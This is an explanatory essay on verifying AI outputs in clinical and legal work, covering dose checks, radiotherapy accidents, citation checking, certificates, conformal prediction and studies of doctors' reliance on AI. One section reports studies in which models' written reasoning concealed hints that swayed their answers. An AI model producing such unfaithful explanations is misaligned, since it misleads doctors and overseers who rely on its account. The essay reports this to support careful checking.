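A dose is often easier to check than a diagnosis, because drug labels state many of their limits as numbers. Suppose an AI tool proposes the full dose of a drug for an 80-year-old woman who weighs 60 kg and has a blood creatinine of 1.5 mg/dL. Creatinine is a waste product that builds up when the kidneys work poorly. The Cockcroft-Gault formula uses it to estimate how much blood the kidneys clear of creatinine each minute:

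clearance = (140 − age) × weight ÷ (72 × creatinine), multiplied by 0.85 for women

For this patient, that is (60 × 60) ÷ (72 × 1.5) × 0.85, or about 28 mL/min. If the label of this imaginary drug requires a lower dose below 30 mL/min, a few lines of code can block the full dose, however persuasive the tool's recommendation. The check would also catch the plausible mistake of omitting the factor of 0.85 for women, which gives 33 mL/min and makes the full dose look acceptable.

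But the program can't check whether anyone weighed the patient. If her true weight is 65 kg, her estimated clearance is about 31 mL/min and the label allows the full dose, so a 5 kg error is enough to reverse the result. A checker can reject a recorded weight of 600 kg, but it can't catch 60 kg recorded instead of 65, because both are plausible. The formula also assumes that her kidney function is stable, which it may not be if she has just become seriously ill. And if the diagnosis is wrong, the program will pass a correctly calculated dose of the wrong drug.

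### Recalculating every radiotherapy plan

Radiotherapy departments routinely make a check of this kind. Planning software calculates how much radiation the machine must deliver, and staff recalculate it independently before treatment starts. According to *Monitor unit verification for Varian TrueBeam VMAT plans*, clinics have made such second calculations since the 1950s. *Verification of monitor unit calculations for non-IMRT clinical radiotherapy* describes how a second person originally repeated the calculation by hand. Today another program often does the second calculation.

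Hospitals also test the planning software before they first use it. They still recalculate each patient's dose, because advance tests cannot cover every clinical situation.

Planning software at a cancer hospital in Panama allowed for at most four shielding blocks, which protect healthy tissue, in each radiotherapy beam. In 2000 an oncologist wanted five, so staff entered several blocks as if they were one. The software gave no warning, drew the same diagram as for correctly entered data, and calculated about twice the correct treatment time. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Investigation of an Accidental Exposure of Radiotherapy Patients in Panama* (2001) found that nobody had compared the result with a manual calculation. The hospital treated 28 patients this way before it discovered the error in March 2001. By May eight of them had died, at least five probably because of the radiation.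 The error arose only when staff entered the blocks in an unusual way, so good results for earlier patients did not guard against it.

A second method can also expose a mistake in how people use the software. At a British hospital, staff corrected doses for the patient's distance from the machine, unaware that the software had already done so. The IAEA's *Accident prevention through treatment planning* reports that the mistake lasted about nine years and affected 1,045 patients, who received 5% to 35% too little radiation. The hospital found it only when it installed a new planning system whose results differed from the old one's.

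Agreement is much weaker evidence when both methods can make the same mistake. In September 2015 the Edinburgh Cancer Centre planned to treat a patient's neck with two beams, one from each side. The prescribed dose was 2,000 centigrays (cGy). At the depth of the target, each beam would deliver 82.6% of its dose at the skin, so the two beams together would deliver 165.2%. The correct skin dose on each side was therefore

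2,000 ÷ 1.652 ≈ 1,210 cGy

A radiographer forgot to double the percentage and divided by 0.826, which gave about 2,420 cGy. A colleague at another desk repeated the calculation with the same method and made the same error.

RadCalc, a separate program, then showed that the manual result was 100% too high, when the permitted difference was 2.5%. According to the Scottish Government's *Unintended overexposure of a patient during radiotherapy treatment*, the staff believed that RadCalc worked badly for this kind of treatment, so they looked for the fault in RadCalc. At some point someone changed its dose per beam from 200 to 400 cGy, and the two results then agreed to within 1%. The investigators could not establish who made the change. RadCalc had detected the error, but it was no longer an independent check once its inputs were changed to match the manual result.

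A program that checks another program's output can miss an error when both rely on the same data. *Commissioning of the Mobius3D independent dose verification system for TomoTherapy* notes that the planning software and the checking software generally require the same measurements of the radiation beam. If those measurements are wrong, the two programs may agree on the wrong dose.

Even a well-designed recalculation misses some errors. In *Sensitivity and specificity of secondary dose calculation*, Wegener, Abu Rashed and colleagues (2023) ran the recalculation program RadCalc on 30 real plans for head and neck cancer and on 30 versions with deliberate errors. The best of the several warning criteria they tested compared the planned and recalculated doses to the tumour region. It missed 4 of the 30 errors and wrongly flagged 9 of the 30 good plans. Another criterion wrongly flagged only one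 good plan but missed 16 errors.

The formula for the share of correct flags also applies to checkers. If one plan in 100 contained an error, only about 3% of warnings under the best criterion would be correct. A plan that passed would have about a 0.2% chance of containing an error, down from 1%. Real figures could be worse, because Wegener and colleagues chose the warning thresholds using the same 60 plans.

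Another check was to deliver the plans to a phantom, a test object that stands in for the patient, and measure the radiation. This missed 7 errors and wrongly flagged 9 good plans. It was poor at finding mistakes about the density of the patient's body, because the phantom has its own density. RadCalc found those mistakes but missed some subtle errors in the description of the beam, so using both checks is better than using either alone.

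Neither method can detect whether a patient is lying in the right position, though a second calculation is a strong check on the dose in the plan. *Quality assurance in radiotherapy* analysed 624 incidents that one centre recorded over ten years, during which it treated 13,385 patients. Errors in setting up the patient for treatment accounted for 40.4% of the incidents, and about half of these were related to shielding. Errors in documentation accounted for 42.1% and errors in treatment planning for 13.0%.

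### Checking a legal citation

Lawyers can't recalculate a precedent, but they can look it up. Checking a citation properly involves several questions, and each of them can expose an error that the ones before it would miss:

1. **Does the case exist?** A search of a legal database answers this in moments and would have caught the invented cases in *Mata v. Avianca*.
2. **Is it the case the output describes?** The name, court, judge and date should match. Lexis+ AI's answer about the imaginary Judge Wilgarten would have failed here.
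3. **Does it contain the quoted words?** A program can search the text for an exact quotation, though a paraphrase is harder to find.
4. **Does it support the claim?** The quoted words might come from a dissenting judge, or from a passage in which the court sets out an argument before rejecting it.
5. **Is it still good law, and does it apply here?** A later court may have overruled it, or it may come from a place whose decisions do not bind this court.

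Software can do most of the checking for the first three questions. The fourth usually requires someone to read the judgment. Databases can help with the fifth by listing later cases that cite the judgment. A tool that links every citation to a real document is useful but easy to overrate, since the link settles only the first question and makes the others quicker to answer.

Even a citation that passes on all five questions may give a misleading picture of the law. The tool may have left out a more recent contrary case, and the lawyer may not be able to tell this from the cited judgment. She has to search for contrary cases herself.

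### Certificates for language models

A program that decides whether a passage supports a claim will probably use a language model, which can be wrong. In *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, Koomullil (2026) proposes separating these judgements from the calculations that depend on them, so that software can at least prove the calculations correct. Koomullil, who works for the company Ascendr, would attach the results to each answer as a certificate.

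To check an answer against retrieved documents, a language model first splits the answer into separate claims. A model then scores how strongly the documents support or contradict each claim. Ordinary software uses the scores to label each claim as supported, contradicted, contested (if the documents do both) or unknown (if they do neither). The software blocks the answer if too few claims are supported, or if too many are contradicted or contested. Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, verifies that the labels and the decision follow from the scores.

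Lean can't verify that the scores are right. Across all the types of certificate in the proposal, five assumptions remain that no mathematical proof can remove:

- The model judged correctly whether the documents support or contradict each claim.
- The list of claims captures the whole answer.
- When the system tests whether rewording a text changes the result, the rewordings keep or change the meaning as labelled.
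- The confidence assigned to each step of reasoning is no higher than the real chance that the step is right.
- When the system compares several answers to the same question, they are independent samples.

Koomullil wants organisations to keep evidence for each assumption they depend on. For the first assumption, they would test the model every month against experts' judgements on documents from the relevant field. The reason to believe a certificate about one output is therefore partly another model's record.

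The main pilot used HotpotQA, a public set of questions whose answers often combine facts from several passages. Koomullil altered one claim in each of 264 answers so that it contradicted the sources, and the system blocked all 264. With a threshold of 0.50 for the share of an answer that needed support, it also blocked 13 of 203 unaltered answers, a false-block rate of 6.4%. At the registered threshold of 0.90, the rate was 22.7%.

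A simpler test that looked only for contradictions caught 97.7% of the altered answers, with a false-block rate of 4.4%. The full method caught six more altered answers but wrongly blocked four more good ones. Since the simpler test did so well, most of the full method's performance probably comes from the language model that detects contradictions, and relatively little from the proofs.

This is a promising result for one kind of error. But a deliberately reversed claim may be easier to catch than a subtle misreading of a judgment, and the method can't detect an answer that accurately repeats a mistake in its sources. Koomullil also rewrote three of the six hypotheses after earlier runs of the pilot. None of the pilots used clinical or legal documents. In the paper's clinical example, the system blocks a drug order because of the patient's kidney function, but the numbers are invented.

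Another pilot shows that a proof can be valid and still not protect anyone. It used Lean to enforce rules on an agent working with files. The rules stopped 67% of the unsafe actions introduced in the test, compared with 28% for a simple list of forbidden commands. The other 33% got through because the rules did not cover them.

### Why an explanation is not a check

A witness proves that an answer is correct, regardless of how the program found it. Language models often explain their answers or write out a chain of reasoning first, and this text can look like a witness. But it describes how the model supposedly reached its answer, and that description can be false.

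To test whether a model's written reasoning includes what influenced its answer, researchers add a hint to a question, such as a remark that an expert favours option B. If the model then switches its answer to B, the hint evidently influenced it, and the researchers check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which models trained to reason in writing acknowledged relying on such hints less than 20% of the time.

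The same thing could happen to a doctor who mentions her suspicion when she asks a model for a diagnosis. The model might give her suspicion as its diagnosis because she mentioned it, but cite only clinical reasons. She would think she had an independent second opinion when it was partly her own.

Other evidence is more encouraging. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier study in which reasoning models were substantially more faithful than models not trained to reason, although the study used only one type of hint. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two 2025 studies which found that written reasoning tends to reflect the real process when the model needs that reasoning to perform well. This might apply to a long dose calculation but not to a textbook diagnosis that the model can give immediately. The paper also cites 2026 research in which models often kept writing reasoning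 long after they had settled on an answer.

*Position* (2026) describes a way to test a model's explanation by changing the factors it presents as decisive and checking whether the answer changes accordingly. If the explanation attributes a low dose to poor kidney function, for example, a pharmacist could ask again with normal kidney function. If the dose stays the same, the explanation was probably false. But if the dose rises, the test shows only that the explanation fits the model's behaviour. The dose could still be wrong, because an explanation can be accurate even when the model followed a guideline that is ten years out of date.

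An explanation can still be very useful if it contains something a person can check. If the model writes out the Cockcroft-Gault calculation, a pharmacist can redo the arithmetic, and if it cites a judgment, a lawyer can read it. It then hardly matters whether the model used the calculation or the judgment to reach its answer, because the pharmacist and the lawyer can check them directly. A person can't check a confidence score this way, because a single case cannot confirm it.

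## What can an uncertainty estimate guarantee for one person?

When a program reports 90% confidence that a patient has pneumonia, that number can be checked only over many cases, even though it seems to be about her. Suppose a hospital collects 1,000 diagnoses that the program made with 90% confidence. If about 900 are correct, the program is well calibrated at that level, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If only 700 are correct, a doctor should treat a reported 90% as 70%.

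Relying on a confidence score therefore still means relying on the program's past record, even though the doctor receives a score with each case. The score can be more useful than one accuracy figure for all patients because it may separate easy cases from hard ones, but good calibration doesn't ensure that it will. In the Danish emergency department, where 7.5% of scans showed bleeding, a program that reported a 7.5% chance of bleeding for every scan would have been perfectly calibrated without helping doctors tell which scans were more likely to show it.

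### From a score to a list of answers

Conformal prediction is a method that uses past cases to turn a program's confidence scores, however unreliable, into a guarantee. It gives a list of possible answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, explain the most widely used version, split conformal prediction. For a program that assigns a probability to each possible diagnosis, it works like this:

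1. Run the program on 1,000 past patients whose correct diagnoses are known and whose data played no part in training it. These are the calibration cases.
2. Give each of them a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the program assigned to the correct diagnosis. If it gave the correct diagnosis 70%, the score is 0.3. A high score means that the program did badly.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest. For a 90% target, the 901st is the threshold.
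4. For a new patient, work out the score that each possible diagnosis would have if it were correct. Return every diagnosis whose score is no higher than the threshold.

Suppose the threshold is 0.85, and the program gives a new patient a 60% probability of pneumonia, 25% of heart failure and 10% of a clot in the lung. The scores are 0.40, 0.75 and 0.90, so the list contains pneumonia and heart failure but not the clot.

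The same method works when the program predicts a number. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) begins with a version in which the score is the size of the program's error. If the threshold is 6 and the program predicts that a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure by 12 points, the range is 6 to 18 points. In this version, every patient gets a range of the same width, however unusual she is.

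### Why the guarantee holds

The guarantee requires the new case to be exchangeable with the calibration cases, which means that every order of the 1,001 cases is equally likely. This is true if all of them are random draws from the same population.

Now sort all 1,001 scores, using the correct diagnosis for the new patient too. If there are no ties, her score is equally likely to be in any of the 1,001 positions. The list includes her correct diagnosis if her score is in one of the first 901, and the chance of that is

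901 ÷ 1,001 ≈ 90.01%

Using the 900th score as the threshold would give 900 ÷ 1,001, or 89.9%, just short of the target. In general, with *n* calibration cases and a permitted error rate of *α*, the threshold's position is (*n* + 1) × (1 − *α*), rounded up.

The argument does not depend on how the program works or how accurate it is, so even a bad program meets the target, but only with long lists. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that if the scores were random noise, the list would be a random selection of answers, just large enough to contain the right one as often as the target requires. A doctor who receives a list of eight diagnoses can therefore tell from its length that the program has not narrowed down the possibilities much.

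The 90% is also an average over all the sets of calibration cases a hospital might have collected. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, gives a formula for how far the rate for a particular set can fall below that average. By that formula, a hospital with 1,000 calibration cases can be 95% confident that its lists will contain the right answer at least 88% of the time. With 100 cases, the figure is about 85%.

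The guarantee no longer applies if the new patients differ from those used to set the threshold, either because of drift or because the hospital copied its threshold from elsewhere.

### What 90% leaves open

Coverage is the share of cases in which the list contains the right answer. Like accuracy, it is an average, so 90% coverage overall could mean 92% for nine tenths of patients and 72% for the rest.

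*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives a more extreme example. A doctor gives each patient a range that will probably contain the patient's blood pressure after treatment. The ranges could be right for 95% of patients overall and wrong for every patient under 25, if they were right for more than 95% of older patients.

Coverage can also differ between possible answers. In the Danish department, where 7.5% of scans showed a bleed, a program that answered "no bleed" every time would have had 92.5% coverage while missing every bleed.

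Doctors are also likely to treat a list with one diagnosis differently from a list with four, but the guarantee doesn't apply to each kind of list separately. If 60% of lists contain a single diagnosis, those lists could be right 85% of the time and the longer ones 97.5%, which again averages 90%. A doctor who reads a single diagnosis as "90% certain" would be overconfident in the cases where she is least likely to consider other diagnoses.

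A better score can reduce such differences. Angelopoulos and Bates note that the method described above tends to cover hard groups too little and easy ones too much. They recommend a score that adds up the program's probabilities, starting with the most likely diagnosis, until it reaches the correct one. This usually makes the lists longer for hard cases, but the guarantee still holds only on average.

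### The limit on individual guarantees

A patient would like 90% coverage for people exactly like her. Without further assumptions, no useful method can guarantee this. Vovk proved this for predictions of both categories and numbers, building on a result in Lei and Wasserman's *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (2012). His theorem covers methods that guarantee 90% coverage for essentially every combination of patient characteristics, however those characteristics relate to outcomes. If each exact combination has zero probability of recurring, such a method must include each possible diagnosis in its list at least 90% of the time, even an implausible one. With 20 possible diagnoses, the average list would contain at least 18. If the method predicts a number, its ranges are infinitely wide on average.

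The proof starts with a patient whose exact age, weight and blood results match nobody in the data. Suppose a second world is the same except that everyone with almost exactly her results has gout. If "almost exactly" is narrow enough, 1,000 cases from either world will almost certainly include nobody like her. In the second world, the method has to list gout for her at least 90% of the time. Since the data will look the same in both worlds, it has to do so in the first world too. The same argument works for every other diagnosis.

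Even a useless method can provide a guarantee for each individual. A program could ignore the patient, list every possible diagnosis 90% of the time and list nothing the other 10%. Each patient's list would then have exactly a 90% chance of including the correct diagnosis.

Barber and colleagues asked whether a weaker guarantee is possible, such as 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of patients, without naming the groups in advance. A hospital can achieve this by aiming for 99.5% coverage overall, because even if all the misses fell in a single tenth of patients, they would affect only 5% of that group. But lists with 99.5% coverage are usually very long, and Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do meaningfully better. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) still describes these results as fundamental limits.

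Estimates for individuals can still be good despite the theorem. Doctors normally assume that patients with similar results have similar illnesses, and the imaginary world with the narrow pocket of gout violates that assumption. Lei and Wasserman show that if outcomes change smoothly enough with the patient's characteristics, coverage for each individual can approach the target as the amount of data grows. Smoothness is a sensible assumption for most patients. It is least safe for someone whose rare condition makes her different from patients with similar records, and the calibration cases can't reveal that difference if none of them had the condition.

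### Guarantees for groups and what they cost

The hospital can get guarantees for groups that it defines in advance. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) lists this as one way around part of the impossibility result. The hospital sorts its calibration cases into groups, such as men and women, and calculates a separate threshold for each. In Vovk's example, a method with a 5% overall error rate is wrong for 10% of men and no women. With separate thresholds, the error rate would be at most 5% for each sex.

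Calibrating each group separately takes a lot of data. Two sexes, five age bands and four types of scanner make 40 groups, so 1,000 calibration cases in each would require 40,000 patients with known diagnoses. A 90% target requires at least 9 cases in a group, and a 99% target requires at least 99. With fewer, the formula gives a position beyond the end of the list of scores, so the method has to return every possible answer.

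Even the minimum of 9 calibration cases is not really enough, because by Vovk's formula one hospital in 20 would end up with true coverage below about 72%. Coverage for a group is also still an average over its members, so the reference class problem recurs within each group.

A hospital could also group scans by the correct answer, using one threshold for scans with bleeds and another for clear scans. A program then couldn't meet its target by always answering "no bleed". This is probably the most useful group guarantee for a screening tool, because missing a bleed is much worse than a false alarm. But a hospital that scans 200 patients a month would need more than five years to collect 1,000 bleeds at the Danish rate, and the vendor would probably have updated the software by then.

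### Answering only some cases

In selective prediction, a system answers when its confidence is above a threshold and passes the other cases to a person. Raising the threshold usually lowers the error rate among the cases the system answers, but it answers fewer of them. Here is an imaginary tool that would get 100 of 1,000 cases wrong if it answered them all:

| Share answered | Cases answered | Errors among them | Error rate |
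|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| 80% | 800 | 32 | 4% |
| 50% | 500 | 5 | 1% |

An error rate therefore means little unless we also know what share of cases the tool answered. A hospital comparing two tools should look at their error rates when both answer the same share, preferably using the same test cases.

The overall error rate also depends on who takes the remaining cases. At 80%, the tool leaves 200 cases to a doctor, and it would have got 68 of them wrong. If she gets 40 wrong, the total falls from 100 errors to 72. If she gets 80 wrong, it rises to 112, and the hospital would do better to let the tool answer every case. Her error rate on these cases will probably be higher than usual, because they are the hard ones.

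The errors that remain among the answered cases are ones the tool made with high confidence. Selective prediction gives no warning about those.

### When a smaller model may decide

The same approach can determine when a small model should pass a case to a larger one. Large language models need more computer memory than many hospitals have. Storing a model's numbers less precisely compresses it but can change some of its decisions. *Do We Need the Largest LLMs for Every Clinical Decision?* (Lazem and Teahan, 2026) tested a method called CERTA that lets the compressed model decide only when its decision is likely to match the full model's.

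The tests of CERTA used 11 older open-weight models and 2,500 decisions based on published case reports. Each decision was whether to accept or reject a proposed medical term or answer. The compressed model's margin is the gap between its scores for accepting and rejecting. On half of the decisions, CERTA tried 50 thresholds for the margin and counted how often the compressed and full models disagreed above each one. It then chose the lowest threshold at which a cautious upper estimate of disagreement, corrected for the number of thresholds tried, was within the target. Cases below the threshold go to the full model.

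The table shows what share of the other half went to the full model for four of the 11, with separate thresholds for acceptances and rejections.

| Model | 1% disagreement allowed | 5% allowed | 10% allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 45.6% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Med42-70B | 100% | 5.8% | 0.4% |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | 20.3% | 7.4% | 6.2% |
| MMed-Llama-3-8B | 36.4% | 20.2% | 12.2% |

Strict targets can be very expensive. Reducing the permitted disagreement from 5% to 1% means that Qwen2.5-72B has to pass on almost half of its cases instead of about one in 90. (The figures are estimates from a version of CERTA that sets and tests its thresholds on the same data. The formal guarantee belongs to a stricter version, which gave similar results for most models at the 5% target.)

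The separate thresholds were important. With a single threshold, OpenBioLLM-70B's overall disagreement stayed within 5%, but the full model disagreed with 17.4% of its rejections, which were too few to affect the average much. Lazem and Teahan then varied the share of rejections from 5% to 50%, keeping the thresholds fixed. Disagreement for the worst of the 11 models was between 5.7% and 9.5% with a single threshold, above the target at every mix, and between 2.7% and 3.9% with separate thresholds.

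The separate thresholds protect against a change in the mix of cases, but not against a change within each class. If a hospital introduced a new style of clinical note that made the compressed model's rejections less reliable, the separate thresholds could fail too.

Separate thresholds also need enough data for each class. OpenBioLLM-70B rejected only 91 of the calibration cases. Even if the full model had agreed with all 91 rejections, the method could have shown only that disagreement was below 7.3%, so every rejection had to go to the full model. BioMistral-7B rejected four cases, so even with full agreement the method could have shown only that disagreement was below 82.2%.

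CERTA controls how often the compressed model disagrees with the full model, not how often it makes clinical errors. If the full model is wrong in 8% of the cases that the compressed one handles, and the two disagree in 5% of them, the compressed model could be wrong in as many as 13%. Lazem and Teahan state this limitation clearly, and also state that the guarantee doesn't apply to any individual patient. They suggest that clinicians next judge how serious the disagreements are.

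### Confidence in generated text

Accepting or rejecting a term is a choice between two answers, but a chatbot can word an answer in many ways. It generates text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to each. A low probability may reflect uncertainty about the facts, or only that the sentence could continue in several good ways.

In *A Statistical Measure of Trust in Generative AI*, Ermilova, Yakupova and colleagues (2026) combined 15 measures of this kind. Some use the token probabilities directly. For others, they compared a small model's answers with a much larger model's and learned to estimate, from the small model's internal state, whether its next token would match. They then trained a classifier to predict from the measures whether a whole answer was correct.

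The results for four small models answering multiple-choice medical questions are given as balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of correct answers that the classifier recognises as correct and the share of incorrect answers that it recognises as incorrect. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Model | Average token uncertainty alone | All 15 measures |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma (4B) | 0.59 | 0.72 |
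| Qwen3-8B | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.50 | 0.66 |

Average token uncertainty was nearly as good as all 15 measures together for one model and no better than guessing for another. A hospital therefore can't assume that a measure that works for one chatbot will work for the next. Ermilova and colleagues found no correlation between the models' assessments of their own answers and correctness on the medical questions, so these assessments were no substitute.

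The highest score also doesn't show which model's answers are safest to rely on. Qwen3-0.6B was right in only 15% of the labelled cases. If the classifier recognises 84% of its correct answers and 84% of its incorrect ones, only about half of the answers marked as correct are right. MedGemma was right in 66% of cases, so even with both recognition rates at 72%, about 83% of the answers marked as correct are right. The base rate has the same effect on flags for brain bleeds. Another language model labelled the answers as correct or incorrect, so the labels probably contain errors too.

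A chatbot can also decline to answer for a reason that the user can check. AVA, a research tool for policy and development professionals, answers from a library of more than 4,000 World Bank reports. If the reports don't support an answer, it is designed to decline, briefly explain why and suggest another way to ask. A user who doubts a refusal can search the reports for the missing evidence. Karnatak, Chatila and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from AVA*, studied more than 2,200 users over five months and found that these explanations helped people understand what the tool covered. They also found that regular use was associated with saving 2.4 to 3.9 hours a week, but this doesn't show how often the tool was right to decline.

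## Do professionals catch wrong outputs when they check them?

Even if an AI system reports its confidence or cites its sources, somebody has to decide whether to accept the output. Most rules leave this decision to a person, such as the doctor who receives a recommendation or the lawyer who signs a filing. These rules protect patients and defendants only if that person catches wrong outputs without rejecting too many correct ones.

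### How to score a person who checks

A person who checks AI outputs has two error rates, the share of wrong outputs she accepts and the share of correct outputs she rejects. Both matter, because a doctor who rejected every output would catch every error but make the tool useless. Researchers also compare the combined accuracy of the person and the AI with the accuracy of each alone.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested CORA, a program that uses a language model to answer dermatology questions and cites its sources. Forty-six doctors each answered 16 questions, then saw CORA's answers and sources and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

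Because the doctors answered first, the researchers could pick out the cases in which CORA's advice could change the result. Doctors switched to the right answer in 110 of the 171 cases (64.3%) where they had been wrong and CORA was right. They kept the right answer in 31 of the 48 cases (64.6%) where they had been right and CORA was wrong.

These counts imply that CORA alone was right in 87.5% of the 736 cases. The doctors did much better with CORA than without it, but they would have done even better by copying all its answers.

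### Relying too much, or on the wrong answers

A doctor can lose accuracy by following an AI too often, too rarely, or in the wrong cases. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates these losses. It compares the real person with an ideal decision-maker who follows the AI just as often when the person and the AI disagree, but picks the best cases in which to do so. The gap between their scores is the discrimination loss, which comes from failing to tell good outputs from bad. The reliance loss is any further improvement the ideal decision-maker could make by also choosing how often to follow the AI.

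A simplified version of the method can be applied to the CORA results. In 219 cases, either the doctor or CORA was right at first, but not both. The doctors went with CORA in 127 of these.

| Strategy | Right answers out of 736 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors alone | 521 | 70.8% |
| Doctors with CORA | 608 | 82.6% |
| Always following CORA | 644 | 87.5% |
| Following CORA in 127 cases, all of them ones where it was right | 648 | 88.0% |
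| Always choosing whichever was right | 692 | 94.0% |

The discrimination loss is 40 answers (648 minus 608) and the reliance loss is 44 (692 minus 648). The last row is an upper limit that no real doctor could reach, because it requires always knowing who is right.

A doctor who follows a good tool too rarely may only need to know how accurate it has been, but one who follows it in the wrong cases needs a better way to check each output.

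Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment with questions from the American law school admission test, in which people working with an AI did better than both people alone and the AI alone. The original researchers suspected that explanations had made participants rely on the AI too much. Participants did follow it too often, but this lowered their performance very little. Misjudging which questions to follow it on lowered their performance more, so a general warning to trust the AI less would not have helped much.

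### Experiments with deliberate errors

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), 457 clinicians diagnosed written cases of acute respiratory failure with chest X-rays. Without AI, they were right 73.0% of the time. Advice from an ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and advice from deliberately biased models lowered it by 11.3 points. One biased model, for example, tended to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. On these figures, AI advice would lower clinicians' accuracy overall if more than about a fifth of it were this bad.

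Doctors trained to use AI can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. Doctors whose ChatGPT advice contained planted errors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those with error-free advice. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the bad advice was probably larger.

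Experience helps professionals catch wrong outputs, but even the most experienced miss many. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

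A doctor who agrees with a wrong output might also have made the same mistake alone. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, had a good way to allow for this. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. The AI produced suggestions every time, but the doctors saw them in only some consultations. When the AI was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched its error in 55.8% of consultations with visible suggestions and in 38.8% of those with hidden ones. The difference could be due to chance. Even if it is real, counting every match as automation bias would have overstated the problem about threefold. (One of the researchers works for the company that makes the AI.)

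Doctors can also do more harm by rejecting good outputs than by accepting bad ones. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), eight pathologists diagnosed 658 lung cases with and without AI, at least four weeks apart. Accuracy rose from 83.2% to 91.7% with AI. The AI was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 assisted readings, and the pathologists gave the same wrong diagnosis in 93 of them. But in 81 of those 93 they had also been wrong without AI, so the AI apparently misled them only 12 times. Across all 5,264 readings, 477 diagnoses that were wrong without AI were right with it.

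The pathologists were a poor check on the AI, since they disagreed with only 27 of its 120 wrong outputs. They also made more than 300 errors in cases where the AI was right. Overall, the AI alone was right 97.7% of the time.

### When a person's check helps

*A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which nine general cardiologists assessed the records of 107 patients with suspected inherited heart disease. For each patient, one cardiologist could use AMIE, an experimental Google AI system, and another worked without it. Specialists who did not know which assessments were made with AMIE found clinically significant errors in 13.1% of those made with it and 24.3% of those made without it.

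AMIE once described an abnormality of the heart muscle that was not in the imaging report, and withdrew the claim when the cardiologist questioned it. In another case, it concluded that one of two measurements of the heart's pumping strength must be wrong because they disagreed. The cardiologist checked the patient's chart and found that both were accurate. The patient had been treated between the two tests, and AMIE had no access to the dates.

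We can't tell from the trial what share of AMIE's errors the cardiologists caught. In 6.5% of cases they reported a hallucination that was probably clinically significant, but that figure leaves out any they missed.

In trials with written cases, it has been harder to show that a doctor adds anything to the AI. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) compared doctors with and without access to GPT-4. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the 50 doctors scored 76% with it and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes two later trials in which AI improved doctors' performance, but neither showed that doctors with AI were better than AI alone.

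Written cases favour the AI, because whoever writes them includes the facts that matter. A doctor on a ward can examine the patient or find out about a treatment that the AI has no record of. A human check is probably most valuable when it draws on such information, which experiments with written cases mostly leave out.

### Explanations, sources and visible tools

An explanation could help a doctor spot a bad output, even though it may not describe how the model reached its answer. In experiments, however, explanations have mostly helped little. Jabbour and colleagues gave half of their clinicians image-based explanations of the models' predictions. With explanations, the biased models lowered clinicians' accuracy by 9.1 points instead of 11.3, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study of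 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%, and adding a heat map raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain.

Seeing a model's written reasoning may help doctors check its output. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases without AI or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output: a single diagnosis, a list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI. The researchers conclude that reasoning helps doctors find and correct the model's errors.

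The researchers' other results support this only weakly. GPT-4 was right more often when it wrote out its reasoning (80% of cases, compared with 75% when it gave a single diagnosis), so the radiologists who saw the reasoning also received better advice. When the researchers looked only at cases where all three outputs were right or all three were wrong, the reasoning had no significant effect, although the results still favoured it under a different statistical adjustment.

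When the AI's diagnosis and its explanation were both wrong, radiologists followed the diagnosis 30.4% of the time when it came with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% of the time when the AI gave a single diagnosis. When the AI gave a list of possible diagnoses, they followed the first one 80% of the time. This is surprising because doctors normally use such lists to avoid settling on one diagnosis too early.

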